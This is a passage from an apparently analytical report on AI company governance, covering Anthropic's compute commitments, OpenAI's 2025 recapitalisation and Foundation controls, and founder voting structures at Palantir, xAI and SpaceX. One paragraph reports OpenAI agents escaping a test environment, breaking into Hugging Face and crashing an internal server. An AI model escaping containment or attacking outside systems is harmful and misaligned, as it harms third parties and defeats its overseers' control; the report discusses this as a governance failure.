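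Anthropic's structure prevents anyone from buying control on the stock market. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI companies can drift from their missions anyway. A trust or a nonprofit parent protects directors from shareholders, but an AI developer also depends on suppliers, lenders and employees. It needs huge amounts of computing power, which only a handful of firms can provide, and those firms earn more when the developer grows. Its researchers can find another job within days. Directors who put the mission first may therefore keep their seats but lose access to chips, money or staff.

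OpenAI is the usual example of people without votes influencing a company's governance. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and nobody outside the board had the votes to stop it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested heavily but had no seat on the board, offered to hire them. Within five days Altman had returned and most of the directors who dismissed him had left the board.

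A good reply to this argument is that a supplier's power comes from a contract, and contracts expire. The customer can also pay off the debt, find another supplier, or break the contract and pay damages. A vote can last as long as the company does, and it applies to every question that comes before shareholders, including unforeseen ones. A lender can make a decision expensive, but it normally can't replace the people who make it. On this view, Anthropic was right to give its suppliers large contracts and no votes.

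People without votes can also press a company to put other goals ahead of profit. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

### How the arguments fare against Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's commitments are large enough to make the worry about drift reasonable. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by its November 2 filing the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The total later reached $900.9 billion. About $70.7 billion of this falls due within 12 months of September 30, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. At the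 third quarter's pace, revenue would be $68 billion a year. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing or raising money to pay for the computers it has already ordered.

This pressure exists even if nobody makes a threat. If the directors hold back a new model for safety reasons, revenue falls or grows more slowly while costs stay the same. Google could also withhold its conditional funding if Anthropic missed the revenue targets. Renting extra capacity at short notice would not easily relieve the pressure, because Anthropic says it currently costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. The company spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, which was the main reason for its operating loss.

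But the offering gave the directors some room to make costly safety decisions. Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before costs, enough to cover about 20 months of commitments at the first year's rate if it spent the money on nothing else. A safety decision that cut revenue by a quarter for six months would cost about $8.5 billion at the third quarter's pace, which Anthropic could afford. It could probably also manage for a while without Google's $30 billion, some of which Google may already have paid through the placement. The same decision would be much harder in 2029 if Anthropic had spent the cash and its commitments had grown.

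No single supplier seems able to dictate terms to Anthropic. It has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud and more than $100 billion to Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade, together about a quarter of the total. Google and Amazon are rivals, and either would probably welcome business that the other lost. This protects Anthropic against a demand from one of them, but much less against their shared interest in Anthropic selling more AI.

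Besides supplying Anthropic, both companies are its largest investors and its largest sources of revenue, according to PitchBook (2026), so if either pulled back, it would hurt Anthropic's sales and its funding at once. Even if Google paid the full $42 billion that Infobae lists, Anthropic would owe Google's cloud almost three times that amount. Google can recover its investment through cloud bills even if its Anthropic shares never pay a dividend, so it has a reason to care about how much compute Anthropic uses as well as how much profit it makes.

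Broadcom's contract is the clearest case of a lender's power. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash as rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. A breach would therefore be expensive, but the directors could still choose one if they thought the mission required it.

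Each of these contracts will lapse, but that is less reassuring when they are considered together. Rijo describes the commitments as stretching over the next two decades, which is longer than many of the founders are likely to stay. Anthropic also keeps signing new ones. Its commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between its first filing and the amendment. A company that needs more computing power for each new model will probably replace an old contract with a bigger one before the old one runs out.

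In 2026 the US Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled on August 27 that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Anthropic's refusal is some evidence against drift, but losing one customer, even a government, is a smaller threat than losing the chips it needs to serve all the others.

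## OpenAI: a nonprofit foundation that appoints the board

Anthropic began as a company and later gave a trust control of most of its board seats. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a company in 2019 because it needed more money than donors would give. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, OpenAI Group. The Foundation has no shareholders, so its directors choose their own successors.

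### The capped-profit design of 2019

OpenAI's founding certificate, included in the papers it filed to register as a charity in California (OpenAI, 2017), establishes it as a "non-stock corporation", which has no shares or owners. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The mission excludes "the private gain of any person", a phrase from the nonprofit's articles quoted in *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI staff and legal advocates against the company's later restructuring.

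In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could offer investors and employees a share of its profits up to a cap. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's board managed the subsidiary, and investors had no vote on its members. In a May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the subsidiary's operating agreement required directors to put the mission above all else. Microsoft, the largest investor, had a licence to OpenAI's technology that did not cover AGI, so the nonprofit could have declined to sell OpenAI's most powerful systems at all.

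On paper, this was a stronger control than Anthropic's Class T share has ever been. Nobody could buy a majority, because there were no voting shares, and no supermajority of investors could override the directors. But if the directors judged badly, only a court could remove them.

### November 2023: the directors keep their votes and lose

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board. Altman and Brockman were the other two directors.

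Investors had almost no formal way to respond. Fortune (2023) reported three days later that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, couldn't tell OpenAI what to do despite backing it with billions of dollars. Some investors considered suing the board, but a lawsuit would have been difficult to win because the company's governing contract ranked the mission above their returns.

The staff's threat to follow Altman to Microsoft worked within days without any use of voting rights. Many employees had money at stake. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) cite a Wall Street Journal report from September 2023 that OpenAI was arranging a sale of existing shares at a valuation of up to $90 billion. Employees who hoped to sell had a reason to want the company back as it was. Loyalty to Altman probably mattered too, and the directors never gave the staff a detailed explanation for removing him.

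Only the four directors could change the board, so they could have stayed in office. But if nearly all the employees had left, the company would have had few people to build its models, so the directors negotiated. Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board, the other three left, and two new directors joined, Bret Taylor as chair and Lawrence Summers. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat and regained one in March 2024. Microsoft received a nonvoting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

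The Harvard Law Review's 2025 survey *Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "superstakeholders" for parties, such as these employees and Microsoft, that have large claims on a start-up's future profits but no voting control. The episode supports the survey's argument about drift, though perhaps less strongly than people often assume. The directors had no lasting successor ready and had not prepared the staff or Microsoft. A better-prepared board with a clear safety reason might have kept more of the staff, but no AI company has tested this.

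### From a proposed separation to the 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would keep some shares, with no more control than a minority shareholder, and do charitable work in health care, education and science.

California and Delaware both objected to this plan in talks with OpenAI, which changed it in May 2025. OpenAI told California's attorney general in a letter that the nonprofit would control the new corporation and become a large shareholder in it (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI completed the change, which it called a recapitalisation, on October 28, 2025. The 30-page charter allows up to 17,870,000,001 common shares and about 5.5 billion preferred shares, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a post on an incorporation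 agent's blog.

| Holder | Stake in October 2025 | Value | Rights beyond those of an ordinary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | Appoints and removes directors, approves certain changes, holds a warrant for more shares |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion | Access to OpenAI's models through 2032 |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | about $235 billion | None over the choice of directors |

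According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Microsoft's access includes any human-level AI that OpenAI creates. The nonprofit therefore lost the power to withhold AGI from its main partner. OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, which gives Microsoft the kind of contractual influence that Amazon and Google have over Anthropic. Microsoft has no right to appoint a director.

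The recapitalisation also ended the profit caps. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) puts the nonprofit's earlier equity at about 2%, plus everything above the caps. Whether the nonprofit's 26% stake is a better deal depends on how much OpenAI eventually makes and on the size of the caps, which the company has not disclosed.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the caps took effect once OpenAI had paid out $500 billion in total. If OpenAI paid out $400 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would receive about $8 billion under the old terms and $104 billion under the new ones. If it paid out $2 trillion, the nonprofit would receive about $1.51 trillion under the old terms and $520 billion under the new ones. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either set of terms if total payouts were about $660 billion. The new terms are much better for the nonprofit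 if OpenAI is an ordinary success, and much worse if AGI brings the extreme wealth that the caps were meant to guard against.

The warrant recovers some of this loss. OpenAI's *Our structure* promises the Foundation "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold "after 15 years", without giving the number of shares. Not For Private Gain treats this as a target to reach within 15 years and raises the concern that it gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. If the test applies only at the end of the period, the Foundation's incentive is to keep the company valuable in 2040, which is less of a problem.

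The Foundation's percentage stake can also shrink as OpenAI issues shares. A September report by Not For Private Gain (2026) values the stake at close to $200 billion, about 23% of the $852 billion at which investors had valued the company. This suggests that some dilution has already happened.

### What the Foundation's special shares control

Dilution does not affect the Foundation's control, because its power to appoint directors comes from separate shares called Class N. These are unrelated to Anthropic's Class N shares. The charter's total of common shares is one more than a round number, which would be consistent with Class N being a single share.

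Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board. She wants the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of public share offerings, to examine this. Anthropic's Class T shares separate financial ownership from control in the same way.

The OpenAI Foundation, as holder of the Class N shares, has the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can also remove them. Anthropic's trust elects only a bare majority of Anthropic's board. Certain changes also require the Foundation's written approval. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between the state and the Foundation, quotes these terms from OpenAI Group's charter and lists the changes that the Foundation must report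 to the state in advance.

| Change | Does it need the Foundation's written approval? | Must the Foundation give California 21 days' notice? |
|---|---|---|
| New wording for the mission | Yes | Yes |
| Sale of the company or another change of control | Yes | Yes |
| Sale of material assets | Yes | Only if it amounts to a change of control |
| New shares that vote on directors | Yes, with an exception for some Class B shares | Yes, if a charter amendment would cut back the Foundation's rights |
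| More OpenAI Class N shares | Yes | Not by name |
| Charter or bylaw changes that harm OpenAI Class N more than other shares | Yes | Yes, for charter changes that materially reduce its rights |
| New corporate governance guidelines | Yes | No |
| The Foundation gives up its OpenAI Class N shares | Its own board decides | Not by name, though it would probably count as a change of control |

The Foundation also has a say in ordinary charter amendments, because the board must propose them and the Foundation chooses the whole board.

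The approval right covers harmful changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", much like the wording that won the Avatex case, so nobody can cancel the Foundation's rights by merging OpenAI Group into an empty subsidiary with a different charter. The right applies only to changes that hurt OpenAI Class N "disproportionately", so a change that cut every class's rights equally might fall outside it. The class vote in section 242 would still protect the Foundation if the change altered its special powers.

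The Foundation must approve new shares that vote on "the election of directors", except Class B shares issued for an acquisition. This exception implies that Class B shares have some kind of vote on directors, even though the Foundation alone appoints them. The likeliest reason is that the drafters counted the vote to remove directors, which other shareholders do have, as part of electing them.

### What other shareholders can do about the board

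Under article V of the charter, as cited in *Not For Private Gain*, shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but holders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On a board of nine, they could remove three directors. The Foundation would then fill the three seats and, unless the charter forbids it, could reappoint the same people.

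Other shareholders can therefore remove a director but cannot choose one. This power might still affect how directors vote, because one who voted to delay a profitable model could lose the seat a few months later.

If every share other than OpenAI Class N had one vote, removing a director whom the Foundation supports would be hard at the October 2025 stakes. The other holders have 74% of the votes and would need about 66.7%, so about nine-tenths of their votes would have to be in favour. Without Microsoft they have only 47%, so they would need Microsoft's support and more than four-fifths of the remaining votes.

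This protection depends on the Foundation keeping its ordinary shares. If it sold them all to a range of investors, shareholders other than Microsoft, which holds 27%, could reach the two-thirds needed to remove a director. The Foundation would still have the power to appoint directors, but investors could remove them more easily.

### The conditions set by two attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could bargain over the recapitalisation because OpenAI's parent is a charity. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review in October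 2024 and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to assess the deal. A year later, she and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to object in return for largely matching conditions.

The most important condition, set in OpenAI's charter, requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. Not For Private Gain reports that this rule is in article III, which no one can amend without the Foundation's approval. The usual balancing applies to all other decisions, including those on prices and lobbying.

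The second main control is the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board. It can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not OpenAI Group's, though he can attend OpenAI Group's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee's authority over the company comes from a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group.

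Several smaller conditions support these two:

- Within a year of the recapitalisation, at least one more director besides Kolter had to sit only on the Foundation's board.
- OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires.
- OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
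- The company must keep to the OpenAI Charter, which is a statement of principles from 2018 and not a charter in the corporate sense.

The OpenAI Charter commits the company to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. This commitment is probably not binding, because OpenAI did not include it in the certificate of incorporation.

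### How the conditions could be enforced, or lapse

Under California's memorandum, either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Delaware's conditions are part of a Statement of No Objection, a notice that the attorney general will not oppose the deal. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, both attorneys general made their positions depend on OpenAI meeting the conditions and kept the right to go to court.

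The 21 days' notice gives California time to act but no veto. If the Foundation planned to approve a sale of the company, the attorney general would have three weeks to persuade the directors not to, or to ask a judge to block it. The period starts only once the Foundation has supplied all the material facts, and the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Three weeks is much longer than the five days Anthropic's trustees once had before a large transfer of shares, but it is not long to prepare a case about a company of this size.

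The conditions could weaken if the Foundation's board gave up its OpenAI Class N shares, which would end the Foundation's powers over directors and amendments. The memorandum leaves that choice to the board, subject to the directors' duties to the mission. The Foundation and the company could also rewrite the contract behind the safety committee, although they must tell California about any material change.

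Finally, the attorneys general could lose interest. Both are elected politicians, and a successor could sign away the California agreement or not enforce it. A state also has reasons to go easy on a large employer. The memorandum mentions the thousands of jobs OpenAI provides and its economic impact of more than $1 billion a year in California.

Shareholders have a weaker claim. The Foundation owns more than enough stock to sue over the balancing duty, but it would be suing directors it appointed and could replace.

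### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk tried to enforce the original mission as a founder and donor. He gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018, and in 2024 sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for "stealing a charity". Microsoft was also a defendant. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 recapitalisation.

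Musk lost his suit against OpenAI because he sued too late. The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had missed the deadlines. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. Claims for harm before those dates were too late. Musk argued that he understood what had happened only in 2023, and OpenAI answered that he had been close enough to know much earlier. The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed all the claims.

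No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promise. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* reports that OpenAI's lawyers denied there was ever a binding agreement to remain purely nonprofit, and argued that advanced AI costs too much for that model. Musk announced he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has. His company xAI did appeal to that court, but in a separate case accusing OpenAI of stealing data-centre trade secrets.

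The case shows one difficulty in enforcing a mission privately. Companies tend to move away from a founding purpose in small steps, and a donor who waits until the change is obvious may have missed a deadline to sue that ran from an early step. The attorneys general are in a better position because the 2025 agreements gave them specific promises with recent dates.

### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

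Robert Weissman of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argues that OpenAI has functioned as a for-profit since at least November 2023. Altman's dismissal that month seems to show that the nonprofit could exercise control, but his return is equally good evidence that it couldn't make the decision last.

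Not For Private Gain makes a more specific argument about the overlap between the two boards. When the recapitalisation took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of OpenAI Group. Almost all the people who can hire and fire the company's directors are therefore those directors themselves, and they are unlikely to dismiss themselves. If they are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power does nothing for the mission and protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group also notes a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to block a takeover by Musk. This gives OpenAI's managers a reason to want the rights regardless of the mission, though it does not prove the rights are a sham.

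The campaigners also regret that the nonprofit no longer manages the whole business or has the right to govern AGI. It now appoints the directors, holds the approval rights and has a veto on safety and security. The campaigners still judged the final deal a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have had none of these powers.

OpenAI replies that its nonprofit Foundation is now much richer, and *Built to benefit everyone* stresses that the Foundation still controls the business and that the company has the same mission. OpenAI also argues that giving every investor the same ordinary stock ties the Foundation's resources to the company's growth, and that the Foundation is likely to be the largest long-term beneficiary. This is a good answer to the charge that the charity got nothing, but a weaker answer to the complaint about control, because a foundation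 whose wealth grows with the company has more to lose from a delayed product.

### The first year of the new structure

The best evidence for OpenAI is Kolter's testimony in Musk's case in May 2026. He said that the safety committee had formally asked twice for models to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review, and that no one had pushed back. His testimony makes it hard to maintain Weissman's claim that the nonprofit never imposes anything, although Kolter did not explain why the committee wanted the delays or how long they were.

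Two months later, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On June 27, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test and decided they did not need to stop it. They restarted the cyber tests on July 7, three days after the AI agents crashed an internal server. The Foundation had kept full authority over these safety decisions. Not For Private Gain calls the company "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to consider only the mission.

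The incident is clearer evidence of poor judgment by OpenAI's staff than of a breach by its directors, because outsiders do not know what the board or the committee heard beforehand. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation. But the attack happened during testing, and a committee that reviews models before release may see little of what happens at that stage.

The committee also seems understaffed. Its members are part-time directors, and by September 2026 there was no public sign that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March, mostly to give away money, and had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is "a grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description is worrying because the Foundation holds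 the veto.

By September OpenAI had not named the second Foundation-only director, whose appointment was due in late October. It had added two directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but each joined both boards and runs a company that is a notable OpenAI customer. The contract that gives the safety committee its approval right was still private, as was the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The first annual report on the mission was due that autumn.

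### The planned stock-market listing

Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reported the company's listing filing on June 9. The filing was confidential, which lets a company discuss a draft prospectus with the SEC before the public sees it. On the same day, Altman published a post arguing for spreading the benefits of AI widely instead of leaving AI to a few companies or governments. According to reports in September, the listing was expected in 2027 or sooner.

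OpenAI does not appear to have announced a founder share or any new class of shares for the public, and its charter did not change between the recapitalisation and September 2026. This is weak evidence about its plans, since Anthropic added Class F only late in drafting.

A founder share with votes on directors would need the Foundation's written approval, because the charter reserves those votes for the Foundation. A founder share with votes only on other matters, such as mergers, would not need approval on that ground. Its holder could decide every general vote without affecting the Foundation's control of the board. The board would have to propose either kind of share, and the Foundation appoints its directors, including Altman.

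OpenAI would probably qualify as a controlled company if it listed on Nasdaq, since one holder appoints the whole board. But its agreement with California would still require a majority of independent directors, and independent committees for audit, pay and nominations. OpenAI Group's board decides which of its directors count as independent, and Not For Private Gain considers most of the current directors too closely tied to OpenAI's business.

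The campaigners want the Foundation to confirm that OpenAI Class N and the safety committee's contract will both survive the listing. If the removal rule survives too, public shareholders will gain a power to remove individual directors that Anthropic's Class A holders lack over the trust's appointees, but they would find it difficult to use. If the rule counts all outstanding votes, holders of 80% of them take part, and the Foundation votes its 23% against removal, everyone else can cast at most 57% in favor, well short of the required two-thirds.

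## Founders with majority votes: Palantir, SpaceX and xAI

The founders of Palantir and SpaceX choose their companies' directors, whereas at Anthropic and OpenAI a body with a public purpose chooses most or all of them. Palantir sells data-analysis and AI software to governments and companies, and Anthropic reportedly modelled its founders' share on Palantir's. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his AI developer xAI in February 2026, after xAI had given up its legal commitment to benefit the public.

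### Palantir's 49.999999%

Palantir's charter recognises three founders: Alexander Karp, the chief executive; Stephen Cohen, the president; and Peter Thiel, a director. Their voting arrangement, which they agreed on with a committee of four independent directors, dates from 2020, when it appeared in Palantir's *Registration Statement on Form S-1*. Class A shares, which the public buys, have one vote each, and Class B shares, most of which belong to the founders, have ten. The founders also have 1,005,000 Class F shares, whose number of votes changes from meeting to meeting.

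Wilmington Trust, a professional trustee, holds the Class F shares and votes them as at least two of the three founders instruct. Under a separate agreement, most of the founders' ordinary shares are voted the same way. Thiel has kept some of his shares out of the agreement and can vote them as he likes.

Under Palantir's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, Class F shares have 49.999999% of all votes, minus the votes the founders already have from their other shares. Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026) gives the figures for the June 2026 election of directors.

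| Holder | Shares | Part of all shares | Votes | Part of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' Class A and B shares under the voting agreement | 111.3 million | 4.6% | 931.5 million | 20.4% |
| Thiel's other shares | 58.1 million | 2.4% | 84.8 million | 1.9% |
| Class F | 1.0 million | 0.04% | 1,265.8 million | 27.7% |
| Everyone else | 2,226.8 million | 92.9% | 2,282.0 million | 50.0% |

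Each of Palantir's Class F shares carried about 1,260 votes. The founders together owned about 7% of the company's shares and had 2,282,040,948 votes, 92 fewer than all other shareholders combined.

Palantir does not currently count as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because its founders' voting power stays just below half. It therefore has to keep a majority of independent directors on its board.

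The founders' small shortfall from a majority hardly matters in practice. Palantir's shareholders elect all seven directors every year, and the candidates with the most votes win. For these elections, the formula counts all outstanding votes, including those not cast. As at Anthropic, low turnout therefore gives the founders a majority of the votes cast, which at Palantir is enough to elect the whole board.

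On most other proposals the formula counts only the votes present at the meeting, so a proposal that the founders oppose needs nearly all the other votes present to pass. At the 2026 meeting, a group led by the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) asked for an independent report on how Palantir checks whether customers use its defence products to violate human rights. The group cited Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that Palantir took over in 2019 after Google withdrew. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace led a second proposal, for a human rights impact assessment. Palantir's board recommended voting against both.

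Charter amendments follow the ordinary Delaware rule of board approval and a majority of outstanding votes. At the June 2026 figures, the founders would have needed 47 more votes to pass one, from holders of as few as 47 Class A shares. Some decisions are harder for them:

- A merger or sale that transfers control of Palantir needs 55% of the votes, so the founders must win over about a tenth of everyone else's.
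- A deal worth more than $50 million between Palantir and a founder needs either two-thirds of the votes or the approval of an independent committee.

These terms protect other shareholders' money but not a public purpose. Palantir's charter states no such purpose and allows the company to engage in "any lawful act or activity". The company's commitments on human rights are in a policy that the board can ordinarily change without shareholder approval.

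### A minimum holding but no end date

Class F shares carry their full votes only if the founders together hold at least 100 million shares or rights to shares, about 4% of the shares outstanding. Stock options count towards this minimum even before the founders can exercise them. Palantir acknowledges that its board could therefore keep the founders above the minimum by granting them more options as they sell shares.

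The minimum also falls when a founder leaves the voting agreement, whether by choice or because of death or disability, by about 57 million shares for Karp, 31 million for Thiel and 12 million for Cohen. If Cohen were the only one left, he could direct just under half the votes with about 12 million shares, or half of one per cent of the company, even if he no longer worked there.

If the founders fall below the minimum, the Class F shares carry only ten votes each at that meeting, together about 0.3% of the total. They regain their full power if the founders meet the minimum in time for the next meeting. The class disappears only when the voting trust or the voting agreement ends. Both are contracts among the founders and the trustee, and Palantir has no general right to refuse changes to them. The founders, who benefit from the structure, therefore decide how long it lasts, at least until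 the last of them dies or withdraws.

Palantir's founders can hold more than 49.999999% of the votes. Without Class F, they had about 22% in February 2026, and they can raise that by exercising options on ten-vote shares. If their own shares carry more than 49.999999%, Class F has no votes but the founders keep the excess. A founder who leaves the voting agreement can also add his own votes to those that the remaining founders direct.

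If the class ends, Palantir's directors move to staggered three-year terms and shareholders can no longer act without a meeting. These takeover defences would replace the founders' votes.

### How Anthropic changed the design

In September 2026, The News International reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve a founders' share class modeled on Palantir's. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, two people familiar with the plan said it would help protect the founders from outside shareholders' pressure.

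| | Palantir | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who directs the special votes | Two of three founders | Usually four of seven founders |
| Size of the block | 49.999999%, including the founders' other shares | 50.1%, on top of the founders' other shares |
| Directors the founders can choose | All seven | Three of seven |
| If the founders cannot agree | The votes go to nobody, which usually blocks a proposal | The votes follow the Class A split |
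| When the special votes end | When the founders' trust or voting agreement ends | After fewer than three qualifying founders remain |

Because the blocks differ in size, selling shares affects the two groups of founders differently. If Palantir's founders sell some shares, Class F gains enough votes to make up the loss, so their total stays the same until their holdings fall to the required minimum. Anthropic's founders have about 61% of general votes today, and selling their own shares would gradually reduce that to 50.1%.

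Anthropic's version seems to require a smaller stake than Palantir's, whose three founders need about 4% of the company. The News International reported that three of Anthropic's seven founders must keep a minimum number of shares. According to Lichtenberg, founders keep their voting power after giving away 98% of their shares, which suggests a minimum of about 2% of each founder's holding, or roughly 4.8 million shares. Three founders with that many would own about 0.1% of Anthropic and control 50.1% of the vote.

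But Anthropic's founders have much less power over the board, because the trust elects the majority.

### xAI's short life as a benefit corporation

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and incorporated it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of Delaware's PBC. Its stated purpose, as quoted by The Decoder, was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of how well the company met that purpose, and a public report on the results. On paper this was stricter than Delaware's rule, which requires a statement to shareholders every two years.

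xAI dropped its benefit corporation status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites CNBC's account of the state filings that recorded the change. The filings were public, but the change went largely unnoticed until Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, found them and CNBC reported on them in August 2025. Musk's lawyers seem to have missed it too, since they were still describing xAI as a benefit corporation in the OpenAI case in May 2025. CNBC also reported that xAI had never published an impact report.

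xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI effective February 2, 2026. SpaceX accounts for both deals as transactions between businesses under common control in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), meaning that Musk controlled both companies in each deal. Investors who had bought into xAI, a company with a public purpose, in 2023 now had a claim on a rocket, satellite and AI group with a different charter in a different state.

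### Musk's votes at SpaceX

SpaceX filed to list on Nasdaq in May 2026 with one-vote Class A shares for the public and ten-vote Class B shares for Musk and a few others. investingLive (2026), citing the filing, reports that Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of all votes. Particle News puts his share of the votes at 83.8% and his economic stake at 42.5%. He would therefore bear a much larger share of the losses from a bad decision than Palantir's founders would.

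SpaceX's Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board on their own. Musk chooses those directors as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, however many Class A shares the company issues. He also fills the other seats while he has a majority of all votes. Anthropic's Class T stock gives its trust the same kind of right, but unlike Musk, who is SpaceX's chief executive, the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

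Only a vote of Class B holders can remove Musk as SpaceX's chief executive or chairman, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told the paper that this was "not common", because boards normally keep the formal power to remove a chief executive.

In early 2024, Musk wrote that he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla, his car company, if it was to become a leader in AI. He said this was "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can’t be overturned", as quoted in *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). At SpaceX, by contrast, the other shareholders cannot outvote him on any general matter.

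SpaceX's shareholders must approve changes to its charter, and the company tells investors that Musk can decide such votes. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where a charter amendment needs two-thirds of the votes unless the charter sets a lower threshold, and Musk holds 85.1%. Class A holders may have a separate vote on some amendments that would harm their shares, but that vote would protect their investment rather than a public purpose.

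If SpaceX adopted xAI's old purpose and required 75% of the votes to remove it, Musk could still delete it with his own votes and a board he had chosen. His votes would narrowly exceed even the 85% threshold that once protected Anthropic's trust. A supermajority clause protects a purpose only if somebody else holds enough votes to block the change. A controlling founder would be stopped by a ​separate consent requirement held by someone he can't replace, such as the trust's class vote at Anthropic or the OpenAI Foundation's written approval.

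A founder's control can also protect a purpose. If Musk wanted SpaceX to spend heavily on AI safety, no investor could vote him down. The written purpose would add little, because the outcome would depend on what he wanted. It would mainly make a change of mind visible and embarrassing, and xAI shows how weak that pressure can be when nobody reads the filings.

### Investors' objections and the founders' reply

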